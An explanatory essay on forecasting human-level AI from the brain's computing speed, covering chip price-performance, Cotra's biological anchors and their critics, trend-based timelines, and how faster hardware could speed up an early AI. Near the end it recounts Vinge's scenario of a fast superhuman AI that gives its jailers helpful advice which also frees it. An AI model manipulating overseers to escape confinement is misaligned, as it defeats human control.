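| LineShine, main TOP500 test | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 22,000 | 2,200 | 22 |
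| Colossus 2 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 11 million | 1.1 million | 11,000 |
| AI chips worldwide, January 2026 | 1.5 × 10²² | 150 million | 15 million | 150,000 |

The last row comes from The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Those chips need more than 10 gigawatts of power, or about 670 watts per brain equivalent if a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A human brain uses 20 watts.

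Colossus 2 also reaches 10²¹ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thought more than 90% likely to be enough to match one human brain. But these are peak figures for chips doing the work that suits them best, and operators usually divide a data centre's chips among many jobs.

### What a dollar buys

Forecasts for cheaper machines depend on the price of computing. Epoch AI's price data end with the last quarter of 2025 because its sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete. In that quarter, a dollar spent on AI chips bought an average of 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. A 16-bit FLOP counts as 16 bit-operations, so that equals 8.75 × 10¹⁰ 16-bit FLOP/s per dollar, and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s cost about $11,400.

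At that price Moravec's 10¹⁴ costs about $1,140, so his 1998 forecast looks almost exactly right and his more pessimistic 2009 forecast looks too late. But the comparison favors him because he counted general-purpose instructions, while the modern figure counts 16-bit arithmetic, most of it done in Tensor Cores and similar circuits. His robot-vision programs also make comparisons and decisions, so they would probably achieve far fewer operations per second on the same chip. The $1,140 is also only a fraction of the price of a whole chip, so nobody can yet buy the machine he described.

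Kurzweil's $1,000 forecast was too early. Several years after his date, the 10¹⁶ operations per second he estimated for the brain still cost about $114,000, more than a hundred times his price. If price-performance keeps doubling every 1.7 years, $1,000 will buy that much in about 2038. Hall's forecast for the late 2020s uses the same estimate, so it is also on course to be too early. His forecast for his preferred estimate, 10¹³·⁵, was much closer. At the average price-performance of AI chips, $1,000 bought that much by about 2023, three years later than he expected.

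Hardware that meets Sandberg and Bostrom's 10¹⁸ estimate now costs about $11.4 million. At the same growth rate, the cost would fall to $1 million in about 2032, between the dates their two trends gave, 2019 and 2042.

Forecasts with a budget of $100 an hour have done better than most of those with a budget of $1,000. Grace expected 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to cost $100 an hour by about 2019. In 2020, a hundred V100s at Carlsmith's price of $10,000 each would have supplied it for $1 million, or $38 an hour over three years. To cross AI Impacts' threshold for its preferred range of brain estimates, hardware had to deliver between 0.4 × 10¹⁰ and 13 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. The late-2025 average is above most of that range, and Google's TPU v6e, at 22.5 × 10¹⁰, is above all of it. If the brain's computing power falls within AI Impacts' preferred estimates, hardware has probably already crossed the threshold,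 well before 2040. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the wider set of brain estimates.

Grace's TEPS forecast is harder to check because chip sellers quote arithmetic speeds, not TEPS. Her assumed growth rate may have been much too high for communication. If TEPS per dollar improved by only 7.8% a year, as memory bandwidth per dollar did on Nvidia's GPUs, even her lowest cost estimate of $4,700 an hour would take about 51 years to fall to $100. But memory bandwidth inside a GPU is only a rough proxy for communication across a supercomputer.

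### The forecast with current prices

The same formula gives new dates when applied to late-2025 prices. Suppose, for example, that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s costs $30,000, about what an H100 cost in 2023. For the price to fall to $1,000, price-performance has to improve 30-fold, which is 4.9 doublings. At 1.7 years per doubling, that takes a little over eight years.

The next table uses the actual average of $11,400 and starts from the end of 2025. It gives three doubling times for the $1,000 budget: Epoch AI's recent 1.7 years, its longer-run 2.46 years, and the slower 3.7 years from the Passmark results. The dates for a budget of $2.6 million, or $100 an hour for three years, have already passed.

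| Brain, FLOP/s | $2.6 million | $1,000, doubling every 1.7 years | $1,000, every 2.46 years | $1,000, every 3.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | About 2011 | 2026 | 2026 | 2026 |
| 10¹⁵ | About 2015 | 2032 | 2035 | 2039 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2024 | 2043 | 2051 | 2064 |

The first two dates in the $2.6 million column come from Grace's prices. She estimated that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s cost $100 an hour in April 2015, and at her growth rate 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would have cost that much four years earlier. The third date is the third quarter of 2024, when the average dollar spent on chips in Epoch AI's sales data first bought enough computing power to meet the threshold. A buyer in 2025 could have met it with a hundred H100s, which together cost $2.6 million and perform about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

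That last result is close enough to the threshold for extra costs to matter. Epoch AI's prices cover the chips but not the servers or networking. Based on Pilz and colleagues' cost estimate, Colossus cost $35,000 per 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At that price, $2.6 million buys about three quarters of the 10¹⁷ FLOP/s needed. Electricity would add about $15 an hour if the machine were as efficient as Colossus and power cost 10 cents a kilowatt-hour.

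Electricity matters far more for the $1,000 computer. At Colossus's efficiency, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s draws 1.5 kilowatts and uses about $3,900 of electricity in three years, almost four times the computer's price. On this estimate, a person could own a brain-equivalent computer for $1,000 by 2032, but running it continuously for three years would still take over $500 of electricity, even if efficiency keeps improving by 34% a year.

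The choice of price moves the date for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at $1,000 by several years, even with growth held at a 1.7-year doubling:

| What the price covers | Cost of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Date it reaches $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Horinger data centre, 2026 | $79,000 | 2038 |
| Colossus, early 2025 | $35,000 | 2034 |
| One H100, 2025 | $26,000 | 2034 |
| Average AI chip bought, late 2025 | $11,400 | 2032 |
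| Google's TPU v6e at production cost | $4,400 | 2030 |

The Horinger figure is the site's capital cost divided by its H100-equivalents. It is high partly because Huawei's chips offer less performance for the money. At the low end of the table, an outside customer would probably pay more for a TPU than Google does.

### Which assumptions give which dates

With a budget of $100 an hour, the forecast date has already passed for any requirement up to about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. That includes Moravec's, Kurzweil's and Bostrom's figures and the whole range Carlsmith gets by counting spikes, though the top of that range is only just within the limit. If the budget is the largest data centre, the date has passed even for 10²¹ FLOP/s.

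**The late 2020s.** To get a date between now and 2030 with a $1,000 budget, a forecaster must either put the brain at about 10¹⁴ or put it at 10¹⁵ and assume very favourable prices. Adjusted for inflation, Moravec's $1,000 from 1998 is about $2,000 today, which brings every date forward by one doubling time. With $2,000, Google's production costs and a doubling time of 1.7 years, 10¹⁵ becomes affordable in about 2028. At $100 an hour, the simplest of Sandberg and Bostrom's emulations, which needs 10¹⁸, becomes affordable in about 2030.

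A $1,000 machine would reach Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ in the 2030s at all three growth rates in the main table. It would reach Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ that decade only at the fastest rate. With a 2.46-year doubling time, it would reach 10¹⁶ in about 2043.

Bostrom's 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for $1,000 would arrive in the 2040s or later, as would any requirement near Carlsmith's upper boundary on an ordinary budget. At $100 an hour, 10²¹ FLOP/s would be available in about 2047 if computing power per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, or about 2056 if it doubles every 2.46 years. A $1,000 machine would not reach that speed until about 2066, even at the faster rate. Dates this distant deserve little weight because they assume that a trend measured over three years will continue for several decades.

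The later dates would also follow if a brain-like program used its hardware inefficiently, even with the same estimate of the brain's computing speed. All these calculations use peak speeds, but CerebroSim ran at about 1% of peak on LineShine. At the same efficiency on AI chips, a brain-like program would need hardware with a peak of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to run at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The $1,000 date would then move from 2032 to 2043, and the $100-an-hour date would move from about 2015 to 2024, which is still in the past.

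## What software and training add to the hardware requirement

A computer as powerful as a brain also needs the right program before it can do what a brain does. This is an old objection to forecasting AI from hardware trends, and John McCarthy made a version of it when he said that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. If AI depends on such breakthroughs, hardware trends cannot show when it will arrive.

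Moravec argued in 1998 that ideas in AI tend to follow hardware, with programs improving at the pace at which researchers get faster computers. On his account, the field stalled while typical programs ran at about 1 MIPS, and it picked up in the 1990s once researchers could afford more computing power. This pattern suggests that hardware limited the programs people had already thought of, but it is weaker evidence that a program for general intelligence would appear soon after the hardware did.

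Bostrom expected neuroscience to supply the software. He had little hope for projects like CYC, whose staff had spent over a decade typing in facts and rules of thumb, and preferred a network that learns as a child does. Such a network would need learning rules, a suitable starting structure and plenty of sensory input, which cameras and microphones could provide. He guessed that the brain uses as few as two or three learning rules, and wrote that "we are not very far from knowing what these rules are". He worried more about the starting structure, because evolution might have wired in each human ability separately, but he thought the evidence from brain development suggested that it had not.

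Bostrom was right to bet on learning, but the method that worked, backpropagation, did not come from neuroscience. It measures the error in a network's output and works backwards to adjust each connection. Bostrom had doubts about it because training times rose steeply as networks grew and because it needed a correct answer for every output. Engineers still use it to train the largest networks. For language models, they get the correct answers with almost no extra work, since any text shows which word comes next.

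### Learning as a computing cost

Machine learning turned part of the software problem into a question of how much computing to buy. Programmers write a fairly short learning procedure, which sets a neural network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network does. Researchers have also found scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a network's error and the amount of computation, data and parameters used. Forecasters can use these laws to try to estimate how much training compute a given ability would take.

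Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a 2022 guide to the best-known forecast of this kind, offers some support for Moravec's view. Many deep-learning methods had existed for decades but beat their rivals only once researchers had enough computing. According to the guide, computing has grown ten-billion-fold since 2010, while the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms has improved 44-fold from 2012.

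People still have to choose a network's structure, its training data and what it should learn to predict, and better choices achieve the same result with less computation. Forecasters call improvements in these choices algorithmic progress. They often combine it with hardware into "effective compute", which counts each computation twice if a better algorithm needs half as many to reach the same result.

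### A lifetime of computing

The simplest estimate of training compute treats growing up as one long training run. A person of 32 has lived for about 10⁹ seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain has by then performed

**10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP**

This is now a small amount of computation. It would cost about $120,000 on chips running at full speed, with their late-2025 price spread over three years of use. Colossus could in principle do it in under an hour and a half.

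The estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP is as uncertain as the estimate of the brain's computing speed behind it. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain gives 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. The calculation also assumes that engineers can match the brain's learning methods and that a newborn brain starts with nothing valuable from evolution. If either assumption is wrong, 10²⁴ is too low, and the calculation can't be used to estimate by how much.

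### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to deal with this by combining several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. She asked when a project could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution. For each anchor, she estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 algorithms, then gave the anchor a weight.

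For the lifetime anchor, Cotra calculated about 10²⁷ FLOP after allowing for machines being less efficient than nature, then raised this to a median of 10²⁸. She gave the anchor a weight of only 5%, partly because it implied a substantial chance that a system on the scale of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, would already have been transformative.

The neural-network anchors carry most of the weight. They start from the assumption that the model does about as much computing as a brain per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second. For reading, that is three or four words. From the model's computing needs Cotra inferred its number of parameters, and from the parameters, by scaling laws, how many examples it must learn from. In outline:

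**training compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples**

The middle term is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. The horizon is about a second for predicting the next word, but might be months for learning to run a long research project. Cotra considered horizons from one second to 10⁹ seconds and named horizon length as her largest source of uncertainty.

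The genome anchor also uses the brain's computing speed, but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. For the evolution anchor, Cotra added up the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each computing as much as a nematode worm.

| Anchor | Median training compute, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
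| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon up to 10³ seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, 10³ to 10⁶ seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, 10⁶ to 10⁹ seconds | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| All of the above too low | – | 10% |

*A concern about the evolutionary anchor* argues that the evolution anchor leaves out the computing needed to simulate the world the animals lived in, possibly a great deal. The anchor therefore may not be an upper limit, though people sometimes treat it as one because they assume a search as long as evolution's must be enough.

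Cotra then estimated what a project could afford. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. She also assumed that spending would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra put her median for transformative AI at 2050, with about an 8% chance before 2030, and warned that the estimates were "very much in flux". In 2022 she moved the median to about 2040. One of her main reasons, unrelated to the brain, was that she had changed her mind about what a transformative model would need to do. She had first pictured a model that could do almost any job a remote worker does, but now thought one that could automate most of AI research would be enough,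 since that would speed up everything else.

### One wrong growth rate

By 2026 Cotra's original median estimate looked too late to many forecasters. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, traces most of the error to underestimating algorithmic progress. It draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared Cotra's inputs, and those of a 2023 update by Tom Davidson, with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold, because training runs used 3.6 times as much computing each year and algorithms became three times as efficient. They had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and this underestimate accounts for roughly three quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale.

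Cotra had said that she had studied this part of her model least. Her main source was a paper on image recognition, in which Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because researchers could work directly on that narrow, well-defined task, whereas nobody could yet practise training a transformative model. Later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task and is faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like this.

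A rough calculation shows how much the forecast date depends on the growth rate of effective compute. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and the middle neural-network anchor is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, about 11.5 orders of magnitude more. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year until 2025 and then about 2.5-fold a year, as Cotra's later assumptions imply, it reaches the anchor in about 2047. If it grows 10.7-fold a year throughout, it reaches it in about 2031. Crox got 2030 when he put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's full model.

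Cotra had also entered the main rates as single values rather than ranges. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that this made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, thought it was a mistake to forecast AI from the brain's computation. In 2021 he pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast AI by asking when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy too differently for the comparison to help. He argued that they use computation just as differently, and that people miss this only because they know so little about how a brain uses it or how a future AI would.

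On his account, the date depends on how much computing is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the available computing. The requirement falls as knowledge grows, so available computing must eventually meet it, but forecasters can't work out when from an estimate of the brain's computing power. He also expected that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones sooner.

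One reply is that evolution designs things blindly, so engineers with as much computing as a brain should find some arrangement that works. Yudkowsky answered that, by the same reasoning, the supercomputers of 1988 should have matched a spider's vision and agility. A more cautious reply is that Cotra's date is a soft upper bound, because training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force route to AI and a cleverer method could only bring the date forward. This defends the calculation but makes it much less useful for predicting when AI will arrive.

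Astral Codex Ten defends more of Cotra's original forecast, arguing that as of February 2026 no new method had made her calculation irrelevant and scaling had mostly continued to work as she expected. Her strangest anchors made little difference to the result because the highest and lowest cancelled out. Using only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would have given almost the same date.

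*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes both points. It counts test-time compute, the extra computation newer models use to reason before answering, as the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, because it raised performance without a matching increase in training compute. On the anchors, it argues that averaging helps when each estimate is a noisy measurement of the same thing. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two, their product is typically off by less than a factor of five. But nematodes do most of the computing in the evolution anchor and have no obvious bearing on how people will build AI, so including that anchor casts doubt on how Cotra chose the others.

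A commenter on that post replied that test-time compute soon costs more than hiring a person, so it gave AI a one-time boost of about two years but left the long-run trend largely unchanged.

Another weakness of the anchors is Cotra's allowance of about 2.5 orders of magnitude for machines being less efficient than brains. According to a reader's comment reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, she based it on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given a similar answer in 2000 or 2040, so they provide almost no information about the algorithms of 2020, which the allowance was supposed to describe.

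Yudkowsky seems right that the brain does not determine the hardware requirement. The effect on a forecast depends on how fast effective compute grows. If the true requirement is 10,000 times higher than the forecaster thinks, the forecast date moves about four years later when effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, and about ten years later at the slower rate Cotra assumed for the years after 2025. Neither side has been shown to be right yet, because transformative AI in Cotra's sense has not arrived and 2050 is still far off.

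### The case for a much higher requirement

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used the brain to argue for the opposite conclusion. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders at OpenAI. They defined transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They listed ten conditions for reaching it by 2043 and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had been met:

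| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms exist | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
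| Depressions do not derail it | 95% |

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" multiplies the probabilities of the conditions it considers necessary and arrives at 0.4%. The lowest of these is the probability that AGI becomes cheap enough to run, which depends on how much computing AGI needs and how fast hardware improves. The paper puts the brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s and gives an 80% chance that AGI would need within four orders of magnitude of that, in either direction. It estimates that the hardware of 2023 was about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than a brain, and expects an improvement of at most two orders of magnitude in 15 years.

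Two orders of magnitude in 15 years means a doubling every 2.3 years, well within the range of measured trends. The five-order gap was somewhat high. At $25 an hour, three years of continuous work costs about $657,000, which at late-2025 prices buys chips with a peak of 5.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. That is 3.2 orders of magnitude below 10²⁰ FLOP/s and 4.2 below 10²¹. Using the price of a complete data centre like Colossus would widen the gap by another half an order.

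These corrections raise the probability, but not dramatically. If their uncertainty about the requirement follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a remaining gap of three orders of magnitude gives a probability of about 17%, close to their 16%. With late-2025 chip prices, the probability rises to about 30% if the doubling time is 2.46 years and about 40% if it is 1.7 years.

Their figure for the brain matters far more. It is five to six orders of magnitude above what Carlsmith considers probably enough, and close to the level he thinks has less than a 10% chance of being too low. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the chips for one human equivalent cost about 43 cents an hour, and even at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s they cost only $43 an hour.

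Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' doubts about chip production rest on the same figure. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled in one quarter of 2026 to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, or about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. That is enough computing power for two to twenty brains on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' estimate, and for two million on Carlsmith's.

Even if a forecaster rejects all of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's hardware premises and treats the running cost as certain to fall below $25, the final estimate rises only to 2.5%. It stays low because they also multiply nine other probabilities. They acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low result, but maintain that each condition is necessary and that they allowed for the links between conditions. Their bar is also much higher than Cotra's in 2022, since AI could automate most AI research without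 robots.

### What the training runs show

The largest training runs now use several hundred times as much computation as the simple lifetime estimate. Google's PaLM, a language model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, more than twice that estimate. Four more years of growth at 3.6-fold a year would bring the largest runs to about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Colossus could perform in two months at 40% of its peak speed. These training figures are estimates, not totals disclosed by the developers, but the largest runs would still far exceed the lifetime estimate if the figures were off by a few-fold.

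If 10²⁴ FLOP were enough with present methods, a human-level system should have appeared around 2022. The systems of 2025 and 2026 instead have an odd mixture of abilities. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task can take a skilled human before a model's success rate falls to 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the longest that METR's current tasks can measure reliably. According to AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, preliminary tests suggest that Claude Opus 5, a later Anthropic model, matches human experts at judging which research ideas are promising, at least where the answers can be checked.

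But the same group does not think any AI company has reached the point where it would rather lose its human programmers than its AI tools. Estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers range from 1.04x (the low end of a METR study) to 4x (a survey of Anthropic's staff). METR suspected that its figure was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

Today's models also learn much less from each example than people do. A person reading four words a second without sleeping would get through about 4 billion words in 32 years. GPT-3 trained on more than 200 billion, and later models on trillions. In 2022 Cotra wrote that she would count a model as learning as efficiently as a person if it performed well after training on only as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime. Nothing in the scaling of recent models suggests that they are close to that.

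The lifetime anchor in its simplest form is therefore wrong for current methods, and there are several possible reasons. The brain may learn with a better algorithm, or start with a structure that took evolution far more computation to find. It may also perform more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s the lifetime total is 10²⁶ FLOP, which the largest training runs passed only recently, and at 10²¹ FLOP/s it is 10³⁰ FLOP, which they have not reached. Models also learn from different material than people do, so their progress toward human ability can't be measured as a single fraction. A model can be trained on more text than any person has read, in dozens of languages, and still be unable to run a company for a year.

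Cotra's own version of the anchor does no better. Her median of 10²⁸ FLOP assumes 2020 algorithms. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year, a large 2026 run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP is equivalent to about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, or about thirty times her median. That is still about 1/300 of her shortest neural-network anchor, which the largest runs would reach around the end of 2028 at 10.7-fold growth a year.

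Cotra's horizon length is the amount of experience needed to judge a change during training, whereas METR measures the length of the tasks a finished model can complete. A model trained mostly on predicting the next word can handle tasks that take hours. Astral Codex Ten treats the two measures as comparable when it rules out Cotra's shortest horizon because models already do most tasks that take people seconds.

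### Forecasts without a brain

Many forecasters now extrapolate from what AI systems can already do instead of comparing them with the brain. For example, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumes that the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every 170 days, and finds that they would manage month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. At that point, AI might start to speed up AI research substantially.

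In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The group still uses effective compute to project progress, but it estimates how much is needed from measured capabilities, whereas Cotra estimated it from the brain. The group now also doubts that training compute alone can measure what a model can do.

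Its August 2026 update uses three measures: METR's task lengths, the revenue of the leading AI company, and coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up programmers). Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleague Brendan give uplift the most weight because it is clearer how much uplift an Automated Coder would imply. Nobody knows what task length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would.

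The simplest version of the uplift forecast assumes that uplift minus one, the extra work AI makes possible, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo puts uplift at 2 today, with the extra part doubling every five months, and thinks an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of about 20. The extra part would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

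All three measures lead to similar dates, which AI Futures Project finds somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same few people chose the inputs for each measure, and they admit they may have unconsciously favoured the answers they already believed. The forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible, with no deliberate slowdown.

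Trend forecasts avoid the dispute over the brain's FLOP/s, but they depend on where the trend stands now, which is hard to measure. The same calculation gives a date of about spring 2030 if uplift is 1.04, the lowest METR result, and around September 2027 if it is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported.

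## Why better hardware would make an early AI think faster

Computers would probably keep improving after the first human-level AI appeared. Bostrom argued in 1998 that this would soon make the AI superhuman, even if nobody improved its software and it learned nothing new. After 18 months, its owners could double its thinking speed by moving it to hardware that ran twice as fast. After a few more doublings, it would be a "weak superintelligence", with about the same abilities as a human brain but far greater speed.

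Five doublings would make the AI 2⁵ = 32 times as fast as a person, so it could do a year's thinking in about 11 days. The table shows how long 32-fold and 10,000-fold gains would take at several growth rates.

| What doubles | Doubling time, years | Years to 32 times | Years to 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor speed, as assumed in 1998 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 20 |
| Computing per dollar, AI chips bought 2023–2025 | 1.7 | 8.5 | 23 |
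| Computing per dollar, GPUs 2006–2021 | 2.46 | 12 | 33 |
| Computing per dollar, Passmark results | 3.7 | 18.5 | 49 |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar, Nvidia GPUs | 9.2 | 46 | 120 |

These figures apply only if the AI thinks at human speed on its first day. If it started at a tenth of that speed, it would need 3.3 more doublings to reach human speed, or about eight years at a 2.46-year doubling time.

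The idea of a mind that is superhuman only in its speed is older than Bostrom's paper. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge called it "weak superhumanity" and used it to argue that people could not keep a superhuman AI locked up. He imagined a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does, so that each of his years lasts 32 seconds for them. Within a few years of his own time, the prisoner could probably think of helpful advice that would also set him free. But Vinge thought speed was the less important kind of superhumanity. He doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight, even if it ran fast enough to live through a thousand years.

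In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom applied the idea to whole brain emulation, since a copy of someone's brain on a fast computer would at first differ from the original only in speed. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls such a mind a speed superintelligence. In a passage quoted in Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), Bostrom writes that an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a brain could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and that one running a million times faster could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic is right, but he exaggerates when he describes a dropped teacup taking several hours to land. A cup falls one metre in 0.45 seconds, which would seem like 75 minutes to a mind running at 10,000 times human speed.

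### Neurons and processors

These very large factors come from comparing the parts of brains and computers. In an excerpt from the same book, reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom writes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion clock cycles a second, ten million times the rate. Signals travel along axons at 120 metres a second at most, while light in an optical link can travel at up to 300 million metres a second, 2.5 million times as fast.

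Because neurons are slow, anything the brain does in under a second can involve at most about a hundred sequential steps. The brain makes up for this by doing a huge number of things at once.

The ratio of ten million does not mean that a computer could think ten million times faster. A clock cycle accomplishes very little, and a computer may need many cycles, one after another, to do the work of one neural step:

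**speed-up = (machine steps per second ÷ neural steps per second) ÷ machine steps needed per neural step**

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, applies this reasoning to transistors that switch a billion times a second and neurons that fire a hundred times a second. If each spike took 1,000 transistor operations in a row, a machine could still think 10,000 times faster than a person. If each spike took ten, it could think a million times faster.

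The page describes 1,000 as a generous allowance, but it covers only passing on a spike's effect, not deciding whether the neuron fires. The page's guess is that this decision would not need well over 1,000 further sequential steps. The claim is also about what physics allows for purpose-built circuits, and existing chips running ordinary programs are much slower.

*Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of the neurons under one square millimetre of cortex, about 77,000 cells with 300 million synapses, on four AI chips made by Graphcore. The simulation ran 22.7 times faster than real tissue, a record for this widely used test. At the chips' clock rate of 1.85 gigahertz, each simulated tenth of a millisecond took about 8,000 clock cycles. Dividing the clock rate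 by a neuron's top firing rate would have predicted a speed-up of about nine million, 400,000 times the measured one.

Circuits that imitate neurons directly can run faster. *Telling neuronal apples from oranges* (Cremonesi and Schürmann, 2019) mentions Spikey, an analog chip that simulates neural circuits about 1,000 times faster than real time. But analog chips usually restrict the size and type of network. Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that BrainScaleS-2, a more recent analog system, would need over 2,000 chips to hold the synapses in their test.

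An AI that works differently from a brain might need more or fewer steps for the same thought. So the measured speed of a working system, such as a language model, is better evidence of how fast it thinks than the clock rate of its chips.

The advantage from faster signals also shrinks as machines get bigger. A data centre 150 metres across is about 1,000 times as wide as a brain, so even at the speed of light, signals would cross it only about 2,500 times faster than the fastest axons carry them across a brain. Bostrom points out that if a signal has to make a round trip between any two parts in under 10 milliseconds, a brain can be at most about 60 centimetres across, but an electronic system could be 1,500 kilometres across. A machine that large would have no advantage left in communication time.

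### Processors stopped getting faster

Bostrom's 18-month doubling was a fair description of processors in 1998. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), computers' speed on single-threaded programs, which do their work in a single sequence, had grown about 100-fold per decade, or doubled every 18 months. Progress slowed greatly after about 2004, and clock speeds stalled.

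Clock speeds stopped rising mainly because of heat. Chips use more power at higher clock speeds, and for decades engineers limited that power by making transistors smaller and lowering their voltage. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) explains that it was hard to get the voltage below about 1 volt, and that the insulating layer inside each transistor leaked current once it was less than seven atoms thick. The post dates the end of rising clock speeds to 2007. If speeds had kept doubling every 18 months from 2 gigahertz that year, processors would have reached 8,000 gigahertz by 2025.

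Most of the progress since then has come from parallel hardware, which performs more operations at the same time. This raises throughput, the total work done per second, but does not directly raise serial speed, the rate at which a computer completes steps that each depend on the one before. For example, adding a second processor does not speed up a program that consists of one long chain of such steps.

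In a postscript from 2000, Bostrom wrote that IBM's planned Blue Gene supercomputer would get its power from massive parallelism rather than from dramatically faster processors, and he proposed measuring progress by the computing power a given sum buys. That measure suits a forecast of when brain-equivalent hardware will arrive. But the shift to parallelism weakens his argument that better hardware would make an early AI think faster, because twice as much computing per dollar no longer guarantees that the same program runs twice as fast. The argument holds only if more processors can make a single mind think faster. Bostrom had already observed that brain-like computation is highly parallel, so many moderately fast processors would be enough to perform it.

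### Spreading one brain over more processors

A simulated brain is easy to divide up because each neuron depends only on its own state and the spikes that have already reached it. Two processors with half the neurons each can do the calculations for one moment in about half the time. But the simulation still has to go through the moments in order, and the processors must exchange spikes before they move on:

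**time per step = total work ÷ number of processors + time to exchange spikes**

Suppose the work in each step takes 100 microseconds on one processor, and an exchange between processors adds 4 microseconds. Ten processors then need 14 microseconds per step, and a hundred need 5. With unlimited processors, a step would still take at least 4 microseconds, so the program can run at most 25 times faster than on one processor. In practice, the exchange also tends to take longer as the number of processors grows.

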